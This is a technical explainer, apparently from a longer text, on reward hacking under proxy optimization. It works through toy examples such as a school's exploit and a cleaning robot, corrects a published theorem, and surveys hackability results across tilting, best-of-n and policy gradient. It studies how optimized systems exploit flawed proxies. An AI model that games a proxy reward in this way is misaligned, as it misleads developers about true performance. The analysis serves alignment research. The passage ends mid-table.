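The covariance rule determines when E[u] turns but not how many times. Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem for optimizers that become more likely to pick high-proxy outputs as a single parameter increases, which include both tilting and best-of-n. Under this theorem, average true reward has at most one turning point in that parameter, for every bounded true reward.

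The possible curves of true reward against proxy reward fall into the four shapes from the previous section, depending on their slopes at the two ends of the proxy's range. A curve that rises at both ends shows steady improvement. One that rises at the low end and falls at the high end shows reward hacking, and the reverse shows reward grokking. A curve that falls at both ends shows decline from the start.

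Four actions are enough to show that the theorem is false as stated.

| Action | Base weight | Proxy reward r | True utility u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 3 | 1 |

The weights sum to slightly more than 1, which makes no difference after rescaling. With t = exp(β) again, the tilted weights are 1, 10⁻²t, 10⁻⁶t² and 10⁻¹²t³.

| t | Tilted weights of actions 1 to 4 | E[u] |
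|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| 10³ | 1, 10, 1, 10⁻³ | 0.83 |
| 10⁵ | 1, 10³, 10⁴, 10³ | 0.17 |
| 10⁸ | 1, 10⁶, 10¹⁰, 10¹² | 0.99 |

Average true utility, E[u], rises, falls by four fifths, and then rises again. The classification by end slopes wrongly predicts steady improvement, because true utility increases from 0 to 1 at both ends of the proxy's range. Under best-of-n, E[u] also turns twice on these actions. It is 0.01 with one draw, about 0.999 with a thousand, almost 0 with ten million, and almost 1 with ten trillion.

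The weights in this example are extreme to make the swings large, but less extreme weights also produce swings. With weights of 1, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.000001, E[u] under tilting starts at 0.09, rises to 0.61, drops to 0.39 and then climbs towards 1.

A developer who relied on the theorem could stop too early or apply too much pressure. In the four-action example, a developer who stopped at the first peak, believing it was the only one, would settle for an E[u] of 0.83 when 0.99 was available. If the true utilities are instead 1, 0, 1 and 0, the averages in the table become 0.99, 0.17, 0.83 and 0.01. A developer who saw E[u] fall to 0.17 and recover to 0.83 would conclude that the only turning point had passed and that more pressure was safe, but more pressure would reduce E[u] to 0.01.

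### Where the proof slips

Khalaf and colleagues' proof starts from a correct formula for the slope of the curve. For tilting, it is the covariance again, in the form

dE[u]/dβ = the sum of u(a) (r(a) − E[r]) p(a) over all actions.

They shift u so that it is never negative, which doesn't affect the argument. The product u(a)(r(a) − E[r]) is then zero or negative for actions whose proxy reward is below average and zero or positive for those above average, so it changes sign at most once as r increases. They then apply a classical theorem by Samuel Karlin, which implies that the average of such a function under the policy also changes sign at most once as the pressure increases.

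Karlin's theorem requires the function to stay the same while the pressure changes. The function in this proof changes because it contains E[r], which rises with β, so the proof only establishes a fact about a different function at each pressure. In the four-action example, E[r] is about 0.01 at the start, 1 at the first turning point and 2 at the second, and the place where the product changes sign moves up with it.

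The flawed step would also rule out reward hacking as Khalaf and colleagues define it. Karlin's theorem preserves the order of the signs, so if a function goes from negative to positive, its average can only change sign in that order. E[u] could then fall and later rise, but it could never rise and later fall, which their definition requires.

In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, Khalaf and colleagues still state that expected true reward has at most one extremum, without any condition on the shape of true reward. This is not always true, because expected true reward can have more than one extremum. However, neither their definition of reward hacking nor any measured curve depends on the theorem.

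### The condition that repairs it

The theorem holds for tilting if true utility u has a single peak as a function of proxy reward r. As r increases, u may rise and then fall, but may not rise again. If several actions have the same r, we use their average u under the base policy, because tilting never changes their relative probabilities.

The proof needs only Descartes' rule of signs from school algebra. It says that a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients, listed by power, have changes of sign. Pick any level c. E[u] equals c exactly when

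the sum of b(a) (u(a) − c) t^r(a) over all actions = 0.

If the proxy rewards are whole numbers, this is a polynomial in t, and the rule extends to fractional powers. The coefficients do not depend on t, a property missing from the original proof. If u has a single peak, then u(a) − c changes sign at most twice, first from negative to positive and then back to negative. So E[u] can cross the level c at most twice, first upwards and then downwards. E[u] therefore cannot rise again after falling, because it would have to cross some level downwards and then upwards.

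In the school example with c = 0.1, the polynomial is −0.09 + 0.081t − 0.011t². Its coefficients change sign twice, and E[u] crosses 0.1 twice, at t ≈ 1.36 on the way up and at t = 6 on the way down. In the four-action example with c = 0.5, the coefficients change sign three times, and E[u] crosses 0.5 three times.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more general result for best-of-n with a continuous proxy score. Let Q(v) be the average true utility of outputs at rank v, where v runs from 0 for the lowest proxy reward to 1 for the highest. The gain from one more draw is then

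E[u] with n + 1 draws − E[u] with n draws = ∫ vⁿ(1 − v) dQ(v).

Adding the nth draw changes E[u] by a weighted sum of the rises and falls in Q, with most weight on those near rank 1 − 1/n. Whether a thousandth draw raises or lowers E[u] therefore depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the top 0.1% of outputs. Because Q does not depend on n, the rule of signs applies, and the curve for E[u] can have no more turns than Q has. It can have fewer, since best-of-n may smooth some of them away. If Q has a single peak, E[u] has at most one.

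The single-peak condition has a mirror image, in which E[u] has at most one trough if u falls and then rises as proxy reward increases. In both cases the four shapes are the only possibilities, but the slope at the bottom of the proxy's range is the wrong way to tell them apart. In Wahi's proxy B, for example, the five outputs have true rewards of 0.10, 0.40, 0.50, 0.90 and 0, in order of increasing proxy reward. These rise at the bottom and fall at the top, so by Khalaf and colleagues' end slopes the average should rise and then fall. It actually declines from the start, because the base policy already produces the worthless top-scoring output half the time and so begins past the peak. The covariance rule is the right test for the start of the curve. The end depends on how true reward changes over the last step up in proxy reward, because only the two highest levels still matter under heavy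 pressure.

| Cov(u, r) under base policy | Change in u at the last step up in r | Curve of E[u] | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up | Rises throughout | School, exploit tied with good lesson |
| Positive | Down | Rises, then falls | School, original scores |
| Negative | Up | Falls, then rises | School, good lesson and exploit swapped |
| Negative | Down | Falls throughout | Wahi's proxy B |

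This table is valid only where u has a single peak or a single trough. That is hard to verify because it depends on true utility across the whole range of the proxy, including scores so high that the base policy almost never produces them. Gui and colleagues show how little a sample reveals about such scores. If two versions of Q differ only in the top fraction δ of outputs, their best-of-n curves after n draws differ by at most nδ times the range of true utility. A second turn confined to the top millionth of outputs would thus change E[u] by at most 0.1% of that range at a thousand draws, which is too little for most experiments to detect, but it could still determine how E[u] behaves at ten million draws.

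## How the method of optimization changes the outcome

Best-of-n and tilting both end at the action with the highest proxy reward, but they can pass through very different policies on the way, so "more optimization" is not a single quantity.

### Best-of-n on the school's table

Under best-of-n, the school gives an ordinary lesson only if all n draws are ordinary, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. It avoids the exploit only if none of the draws is an exploit, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. A good lesson therefore has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ, the exploit has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and

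E[u] = 2(0.99ⁿ) − 0.9ⁿ − 1.

| n | P(ordinary) | P(good) | P(exploit) | E[r] | E[u] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.63 | −0.27 |

With best-of-n sampling, average true utility peaks near 0.52 at 17 draws and falls below its starting value at 62. Tilting on the same scores never raises it above 0.144. At t ≈ 9.35, tilting has the same average proxy reward as best-of-17, 0.99, but its average true utility is −0.01, so average proxy reward alone doesn't show which policy is better.

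The outcomes differ because the two methods favor the exploit over a good lesson by different amounts. A good lesson scores 1 point more than an ordinary one, and the exploit scores 1 point more than a good lesson, so tilting multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring action by 9.35 in both comparisons. Best-of-n with 17 draws multiplies the odds of a good lesson against an ordinary one by about 40, but the odds of the exploit against a good lesson by only 2.1. The school can pick an action only if it appears among the draws, so best-of-n can't make any action more than n times as common as it was.

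Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it would give the same policies if the exploit's proxy reward were 1.01 instead of 2. With tilting, the average true utility E[u] would then reach 0.78, and it would return to zero at β = 220 instead of 2.2. If the exploit's proxy reward were 20, best-of-n would still give the same policies, but tilting would lower E[u] from the first step.

Neither method is safer in general. Best-of-n did better on the school's original scores because the exploit was rare and its proxy score was far above the others. In Wahi's proxy B, the worthless output makes up half of the base policy's output and outscores the best output by only 0.05. Best-of-n with just four draws cuts average true reward from 0.31 to 0.05. Tilting at β = 20 reaches about the same average proxy reward, 0.89, with an average true reward of 0.095.

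*Soft* best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β r). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) argues from an upper bound on true reward that, when the proxy is imperfect, some intermediate β is best for a given n. The school's table fits this at 100 draws, where a β of 1.5 raises E[u] from −0.27 to about 0.15. At 17 draws, though, slight softening lowers E[u] because it replaces good lessons with ordinary ones more often than it replaces the exploit with a good lesson.

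Best-of-n and tilting behave alike in some settings. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that the KL divergence per symbol between the two policies tends to zero as outputs grow long, provided n grows exponentially with length and β is matched to n. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Under both methods, the highest true reward they could reach grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This doesn't rule out the school's problem, however, because they tilted within a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. A pool of that size would usually miss an exploit that the base policy produces once in a million responses.

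### Policy gradient

Policy gradient is gradient ascent on the average proxy reward. Shang and colleagues analyse it for a single prompt with a finite list of outputs. Each output has a feature vector, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that vector's inner product with the parameters θ. In the simplest case, as before, each output has its own parameter, and the parameter for output a grows at the rate p(a)(r(a) − E[r]).

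The gradient includes the factor p(a) because raising an output's parameter slightly multiplies its weight by a number just above one. If the output has a probability of 30%, this moves a noticeable amount of probability towards it. If it has a probability of 1%, hardly any probability moves, so E[r] hardly changes even if the output's score is high. The gradient measures this change in E[r], so it is small for rare outputs.

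In the school example, that weak pull is a benefit. Solving the equations numerically shows that when gradient ascent reaches an average proxy reward of 0.99, the school gives good lessons 96% of the time and uses the exploit 1.5% of the time. Average true utility is then 0.94, compared with 0.52 for best-of-n and −0.01 for tilting. The exploit is so rare at first that the school gives good lessons almost all the time before the exploit becomes common. But the exploit has the highest proxy reward, so it eventually replaces the good lessons, and average true utility ends at −1 under all three methods.

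The same weak pull is a drawback when the rare output is the best one. Shang and colleagues therefore classify proxy errors by their effect on training.

| Error in the proxy | Effect under policy gradient |
|---|---|
| A poor output scores above the best output | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
| A poor output that starts out more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall on it |
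| An output gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | Usually harmless: the output tends not to gain probability |
| An output that is very rare at the start gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited training time |
| A mediocre output that starts out more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be helpful: keeps training from stalling on it |

To see how the last kind of error helps, take the true rewards from one of Shang and colleagues' simulations: 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one, and −1 for many bad ones. Suppose the best output starts with a probability of 1%, the mediocre one with 30%, and the bad ones share the remaining 69%. The average true reward is then −0.44. If we train on true reward, each output's parameter changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This rate is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372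 for the mediocre output and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best one. The mediocre output's parameter therefore grows about 26 times as fast, even though its true reward is lower.

If the proxy now wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, the average proxy reward is −0.98, and only the best output is above it. The best output's parameter grows at 0.020 while all the others shrink, so training moves directly toward that output.

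Shang and colleagues prove that, if the best output starts with a small enough probability p, training on the true reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) units of time to get close to the best result. Training on the erroneous proxy takes at most on the order of 1/p. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows slowly as p shrinks, and is only about 3 when p is one in a million, ignoring constants. The result also depends on the outputs' features, because if the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, learning one helps with learning the other, and the mediocre output need not slow training.

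The error that helps policy gradient badly hurts best-of-n. When best-of-n ranks ten draws by true reward, the average true reward in the example is 0.78, because the draws nearly always include the mediocre output and it usually ranks highest. If the proxy scores the mediocre output at −1, it ties with the bad ones. Best-of-n then selects the best output only 10% of the time and otherwise returns the mediocre and bad outputs in their original proportions, so the average true reward drops to −0.32.

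Shang and colleagues tested the effect of partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb while also meeting a second requirement. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. But some unequal pairs were learnable only with partial credit, so the model's starting probabilities of following each instruction don't fully predict which reward will work.

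### Imitating successes

Another common method samples outputs from the base policy, keeps those that meet a success criterion, and trains the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that exact imitation of this kind never lowers the success rate. It also tightly limits how likely rare actions can become. For an action with base probability δ, a fixed limit on KL divergence allows a maximum probability that shrinks like 1/log(1/δ) as δ gets smaller. Imitation implicitly obeys a limit on χ² divergence instead, under which the maximum shrinks much faster, like √δ.

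But the guarantee covers only the criterion that the successes meet. Suppose the school's examiners mark a lesson as a success with probability r/2, which is 0 for an ordinary lesson, a half for a good one and 1 for the exploit. Imitating the successes eliminates ordinary lessons in one round and doubles the odds of the exploit against a good lesson in every round. After k rounds,

E[u] = (9 − 2ᵏ) / (9 + 2ᵏ),

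which is 0.64 after one round, 0.38 after two, 0.06 after three and −0.28 after four. The success rate rises every time.

Russo's example has 100 actions with random payoffs. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. If success means a payoff above a moderately high threshold, imitating successful actions favours the reliable action and improves the average payoff by more than imitation without a threshold would. If the threshold is too high, imitation favours the volatile actions that occasionally clear it, and the average payoff falls.

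### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares optimizing a model's weights, the selection among its outputs, and the prompt it is given every time. Changes to a prompt are easy to inspect and reverse, but their effects are harder to foresee. A one-line instruction may change behaviour much more than a long addition, so limiting the number of edits does not limit how far the policy moves.

Wahi compares the methods on the five-output example, using a simple stand-in for each. Tilting represents training the weights, and best-of-n represents selection. The stand-in for prompts has one adjustable setting between −2 and 2, which shifts probability along a fixed direction, from output a towards output e or back. The average true reward starts at 0.309, and the table gives its value at the end of each method's range.

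| Stand-in | Proxy A (overrates rare outputs) | Proxy B (overrates a common output) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: tilting at β = 20 | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Selection: best of 4,096 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Prompt: setting at its limit | 0.603 | 0.042 |

With proxy A, the prompt's limited range helps because it stops the policy from concentrating on output e. With proxy B, the same range still allows serious damage because the overrated output is already common. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because Wahi chose where each range ends, and real prompts and real training don't follow these formulas. They do show that a method with a limited range can still do badly when the proxy overrates an output that the base policy already produces often.

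### Distance from the base policy

KL divergence does not put all these methods on one scale. Wahi shows this with an example of three outputs, each with a true reward of 0 and a probability of one third under the base policy. The proxy wrongly gives the second output a reward of 1.

| Class | Alternative to the base policy | KL divergence | Largest gap in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.333 |
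| B | 0.333, 0.40, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Class A includes a policy about twenty times as far from the base policy as any in class B, yet class B has the larger gap between average proxy and true reward. The distant policy moves away from the overrated output, so the largest gap in class A is the base policy's own, while the nearby policy in class B moves towards that output and widens the gap. True reward is constant in this example, so it shows only how the gaps compare, not a fall in true reward.

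If changing a model's weights can produce every policy that a set of prompts can, the largest possible gap between proxy reward and true utility is at least as large for the weights as for the prompts. Even then, an optimizer searching over the weights may never find the policy with that gap.

In the school's table, tilting needs a KL divergence of 1.25 to reach an average proxy reward of 0.99, best-of-n needs 1.52 and gradient ascent needs 2.19. Here too, the methods with a larger KL divergence have higher true utility. Tilting needs the least KL because it heavily uses the rare, top-scoring action, which happens to be the exploit.

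In measurements on language models, different optimization methods also give different results at the same distance. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization typically reached a KL of around 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) before the true objective started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same KL. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* compares tilting with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The trained model achieved about half the gain that tilting would have given at the same KL.

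Average proxy reward may be a better scale than KL for comparing methods in practice. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike than when plotted against KL. Reinforcement learning still lagged at first and then reached a higher peak. The differences are much larger in the school's table, where the same average proxy reward comes with true utilities of −0.01, 0.52 and 0.94.

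### Judging a proxy

So we can't judge how good a proxy is without knowing the base policy and the optimizer. Developers mostly evaluate reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better output higher. Perfect accuracy is enough for best-of-n, because only the ranking matters there.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make policy gradient training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy usually produces. A much less accurate model can raise true reward faster if its scores for those outputs differ more. The size of this effect depends on the policy, because the same reward model may give widely varying scores to one language model's usual outputs and nearly equal scores to another's.

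One set of experiments trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several proxy reward models and used a separate reward model as the true reward. One proxy ranked every pair of outputs correctly, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.111 across the policy's outputs. The others ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630. The perfect ranker raised true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiments deliberately included the perfect ranker. An average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because true reward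 levels off sooner under an inaccurate proxy and may then fall.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a similar difference between optimizers. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on unfamiliar prompts, scored well on the benchmark and worked well for best-of-n, but did worse with PPO, a common policy gradient method.

Shang and colleagues tried to build a better measure from their classification of errors. Their "harm-aware" accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse output's proxy reward is below the policy's current average, since such an output usually won't gain probability. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked which measure best predicted the increase in true reward. The new measure usually predicted it better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the increase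 stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to comparisons between outputs the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. Both kinds of accuracy were much worse predictors when calculated on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

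## Which proxies can never mislead

Whether a flawed proxy does harm depends on the base policy and the optimizer, and a developer may not know in advance how either will behave. A proxy that is safe however the policy changes would therefore be useful. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out which proxies meet that standard and found that almost none do.

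Two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if some switch from one policy in the set to another raises E[r] and lowers E[u]. If no switch does this, the rewards are *unhackable*. Unhackable rewards don't have to move together, since a switch may change one average without changing the other.

Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so the true reward is 1 for each room, written [1, 1, 1], and cleaning any two rooms earns 2. The robot cannot randomize, so it has eight policies, one for each set of rooms.

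The proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen but never misleads. Any switch that raises this proxy raises it by at least 1 and reduces the reward from the kitchen by at most 1, so true reward never falls. The proxy [1, 0, 0] can mislead, because switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic alone raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy can also mislead by treating rooms as equal when they are not.

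| True reward | Proxy | A switch that raises the proxy and lowers true reward |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | None |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Bedroom and kitchen → attic |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | None |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Kitchen → attic and bedroom |

Roughly, a proxy can omit details if together they matter less than any one detail it includes. The proxy [1, 1, 0] barely meets this condition. If the kitchen's true reward were 1.1 instead of 1, switching from the kitchen to the attic would raise the proxy but lower the true reward.

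This proxy also passes only because the robot cannot randomize. If the robot cleans only the kitchen, it gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it instead tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails, its average proxy reward rises to 0.5 and its average true reward falls to 0.5.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

When a policy can assign any probabilities to a finite list of actions, a short proof shows which proxies are unhackable. Changing the policy means adding some amount d(a) to each probability, where the amounts sum to zero. Both averages are linear in the probabilities, so

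change in E[r] = the sum of d(a) r(a) over all actions

change in E[u] = the sum of d(a) u(a) over all actions.

If the policy gives every action some probability, any such shift is possible as long as it is small enough.

Now put r and u on a common footing. Subtract from r its plain average over the actions, with every action counting equally, and then divide by a positive number so that the squared scores sum to one. Call the result r̂, and do the same to u to get û. This is possible unless one of the scores is constant, and it doesn't affect which shifts raise or lower each average. Let c be the sum of r̂(a) û(a), and consider the shift

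d(a) = ε (r̂(a) − û(a)), with ε small and positive.

The shift changes the average of r̂ by ε(1 − c) and the average of û by −ε(1 − c), where c is below 1 unless r̂ and û are identical. So it raises E[r] and lowers E[u] unless r = k u + m for some constants k > 0 and m. In that case E[r] = k E[u] + m, so the two averages always rise and fall together.

In the school's three-action table, r is (0, 1, 2) and u is (0, 1, −1), so the recipe gives a shift proportional to (−1, −1, 2). Moving one percentage point from ordinary lessons and one from good lessons to the exploit changes the base policy from 90/9/1 to 89/8/3. This raises E[r] from 0.11 to 0.14 and lowers E[u] from 0.08 to 0.05.

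### The exact theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove their result for Markov decision processes, the standard model of a system that acts repeatedly and whose actions affect the situations, or states, it faces next. A policy sets the probability of each action in every state, and the averages are no longer linear in those probabilities. For example, tossing a coin once and then walking left or right along a corridor for good is very different from tossing a coin at every step. But the averages are linear in the policy's *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Visit counts can therefore replace the probabilities used above.

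The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the set includes some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. Any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set are equivalent on it, meaning they rank all its policies in the same order. A reward is trivial if its average is the same under every policy in the set.

People often misquote this result by leaving out equivalence. The paper's abstract states that two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant", and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the result similarly. Taken literally, that is false, because r = 2u + 5 is not constant and no policy change can raise its average while lowering E[u]. Skalse's later blog post about the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives all three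 cases: r is trivial, u is trivial, or the two order all policies alike. In a sequential problem, r can also be equivalent to u without being a rescaled copy of it. For example, r might add to u a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it that cancel out over time.

The theorem still applies if we consider only sensible policies, because the nearly optimal policies contain an open set, as do the nearly deterministic ones and those sufficiently close to a given base policy. Limiting KL divergence therefore makes the harmful switches smaller but does not remove them.

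*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theorem to systems that plan with the right reward but an imperfect model of their environment. If the predicted and actual average rewards order the policies differently, and neither is constant, some switch between policies raises the predicted average but lowers the actual one. The proof compares the directions in which the two averages rise fastest. Wherever these directions differ, some small step raises one average and lowers the other.

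### Finite sets and simplifications

The proof relies on small shifts of probability, which may lead to policies outside a finite set. Skalse and colleagues show that on a finite set, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They start with r = u and gradually change the scores until r = −u, without ever making r constant on the set. By the end every ranking has reversed, and two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. Stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that scores some policies equally when u ranks them differently, but reverses none of u's rankings.

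In the school example, u is (0, 1, −1) for ordinary lessons, good lessons and exploits. Raising the exploit's score until it first ties with another action gives the proxy r = (0, 1, 0). If the school must pick a single action, no switch can raise this proxy and lower true utility. If it can mix actions, the proxy is hackable. For example, moving from an even mix of good and ordinary lessons to 60% good lessons and 40% exploits raises E[r] from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers E[u] from 0.5 to 0.2.

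This result, as first published, assumed only that two policies had different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. For example, with just two actions to choose between, a proxy can rank them correctly, rank them backwards or tie them, and a proxy that ties them is trivial.

Skalse and colleagues call the proxy (0, 1, 0) a *simplification* of u. A simplification turns at least one of u's strict rankings into a tie, keeps all of u's ties, and never reverses a ranking. For the robot, [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2] because it only drops distinctions between rooms. The unhackable proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1] because it assigns different values to the attic and the kitchen, which have equal value under the true reward.

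A designer can't always choose which distinctions to drop. Suppose the owner doesn't care whether the attic is clean as long as the other two rooms are. Because the robot's reward is a sum over rooms, the designer can only express this by giving the attic a value of 0, but then the attic doesn't count when the other rooms are dirty either.

Skalse doubts that the result for finite sets will help much in practice, because the proxy is essentially the true reward changed very slightly. Anyone who could write down such a proxy would already know the true reward almost exactly.

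### Hackable does not mean hacked

One objection is that a proxy can count as hackable because a harmful switch exists, even if an optimizer would never make it. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "strict, arguably too strict", and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Part of the problem is that the definition treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically. A robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which is enough to make the pair hackable, but a robot is unlikely to discover this while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which could appear early in training and lead developers to trust the proxy before further optimization lowers the true reward.

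Even so, they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". But hackability does not imply that optimization is unsafe. For example, when the exploit earns the same proxy reward as a good lesson, so that r is (0, 1, 1), the rewards are hackable because replacing ordinary lessons with exploits raises E[r] and lowers E[u]. Yet tilting on this proxy never lowers average true utility.

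For tilting, the covariance rule gives a much weaker condition for safety. We can write the covariance as a sum over pairs of actions:

Cov(u, r) = ½ × the sum of p(a) p(b) (u(a) − u(b)) (r(a) − r(b)) over all a and b.

If r never ranks two actions in the opposite order from u, no term is negative, so tilting never lowers E[u], whatever the base policy. If r ranks even one pair in the opposite order, tilting lowers E[u] from the start when the base policy uses only those two actions. So a proxy is safe to tilt on from every base policy exactly when it is unhackable over the single actions, as [1, 1, 0] is for the robot. Such a proxy is also safe for best-of-n. This condition is hard to meet for a language model, because the proxy must not misrank any two texts the model could write.

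Policy gradient can lower average true utility even with a proxy that meets this condition. Suppose an ordinary lesson has r = 0 and u = 0, a good lesson has r = 1 and u = 1, and a third kind has r = 10 and u = 1. The school gives them 10%, 80% and 10% of the time, so E[r] is 1.8. With one parameter per action, the earlier formula p(a)(r(a) − E[r]) gives the parameters' rates of change as −0.18 for ordinary lessons and −0.64 for good ones. The parameter for good lessons falls faster because they are more common. As a result, ordinary lessons become more frequent at first and average true utility falls, even though the proxy ranks no two actions in the wrong order. A guarantee for every optimizer therefore needs a stricter condition than one for tilting.

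Another way to relax the definition is to ignore small disagreements, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for world models, and the same argument works for a table of actions if r and u share a scale. A switch that raises E[r] by more than ε and lowers E[u] by more than ε increases E[r] − E[u] by more than 2ε. But no switch can increase E[r] − E[u] by more than the difference between the largest and smallest values of r(a) − u(a). In the school's table these values are 3 and 0, so no switch can both raise E[r] and lower E[u] by more than 1.5. Switching from an even mix of ordinary and good lessons to only exploits raises E[r] and lowers E[u] by exactly 1.5. Planning with a world model is harder to protect because errors build up over time. The paper's simplest bound on the size of these disagreements grows with the square of the planning horizon.

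Comparing fewer policies also weakens the requirement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls the original definition "particularly strict", proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable when the only policies compared are a reference policy and the policy that maximizes the proxy. The maximizing policy then can't have lower true utility than the reference policy, but policies in between still can. In the school example, if the good lesson and the exploit swapped true utilities, the proxy would meet this weaker requirement even though E[u] would fall before rising.

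### When an optimizer takes the harmful step

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why an optimizer might raise true utility for a while and then lower it. With three actions, every policy is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for always choosing one action, and along each edge one action has a probability of zero. E[r] and E[u] are both linear, so each has its own direction of fastest increase, which is the same everywhere inside the triangle. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, a step in E[r]'s direction also raises E[u].

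Steepest ascent moves in whichever available direction raises E[r] fastest. Inside the triangle, it follows r's direction in a straight line. At an edge, continuing that way would make a probability negative, so it turns and follows the edge. The new direction still raises E[r], but it may lower E[u].

For example, suppose drilling replaces the exploit as the third action. Drilling has r = 2 and u = 1, while a good lesson has r = 1 and u = 2. An ordinary lesson still has 0 for both, and the school starts with equal shares of all three.

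| Point on the path | Ordinary | Good | Drill | E[r] | E[u] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches the edge | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At first, drilling replaces ordinary lessons, which raises both average proxy reward and average true utility. Once the ordinary lessons run out, drilling can grow only by replacing good lessons, so average true utility falls.

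Whether such a fall is possible depends on the angle between r and u and on how far the path turns. Here r and u are 60 degrees apart, and at the edge the path turns 60 degrees away from u. It then heads 120 degrees from u, so E[u] falls. If r and u had been less than 30 degrees apart, the same turn would have left the path within 90 degrees of u, and E[u] could not have fallen. A wider angle makes a fall possible but not certain, because the path may turn towards u instead. With true utilities of 1, 0 and 2, for example, u is again 60 degrees from r, but E[u] rises along the whole path.

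With more actions, the feasible policies form a many-sided solid, and the path may turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, under steepest ascent, a turn never increases the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. In the example, this rate halves from 1.41 to 0.71. As the rate drops, the path points further away from r's direction, so a later stretch can lower E[u] even when r and u are fairly close. They use this to explain why more optimization makes a fall more likely. They also use the angle to derive a rule for stopping early. In about a fifth of their simulated experiments, they observed a rise followed by a fall.

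They expect most training methods to follow roughly the path of steepest ascent, but the methods in the earlier examples can behave quite differently. The cosine of the angle between r and u is their correlation when all actions are weighted equally, but the first step of tilting depends on their correlation when actions are weighted by their probability under the base policy.

| Example | Angle between r and u | Correlation, actions counted equally | Correlation under base policy |
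|---|---|---|---|
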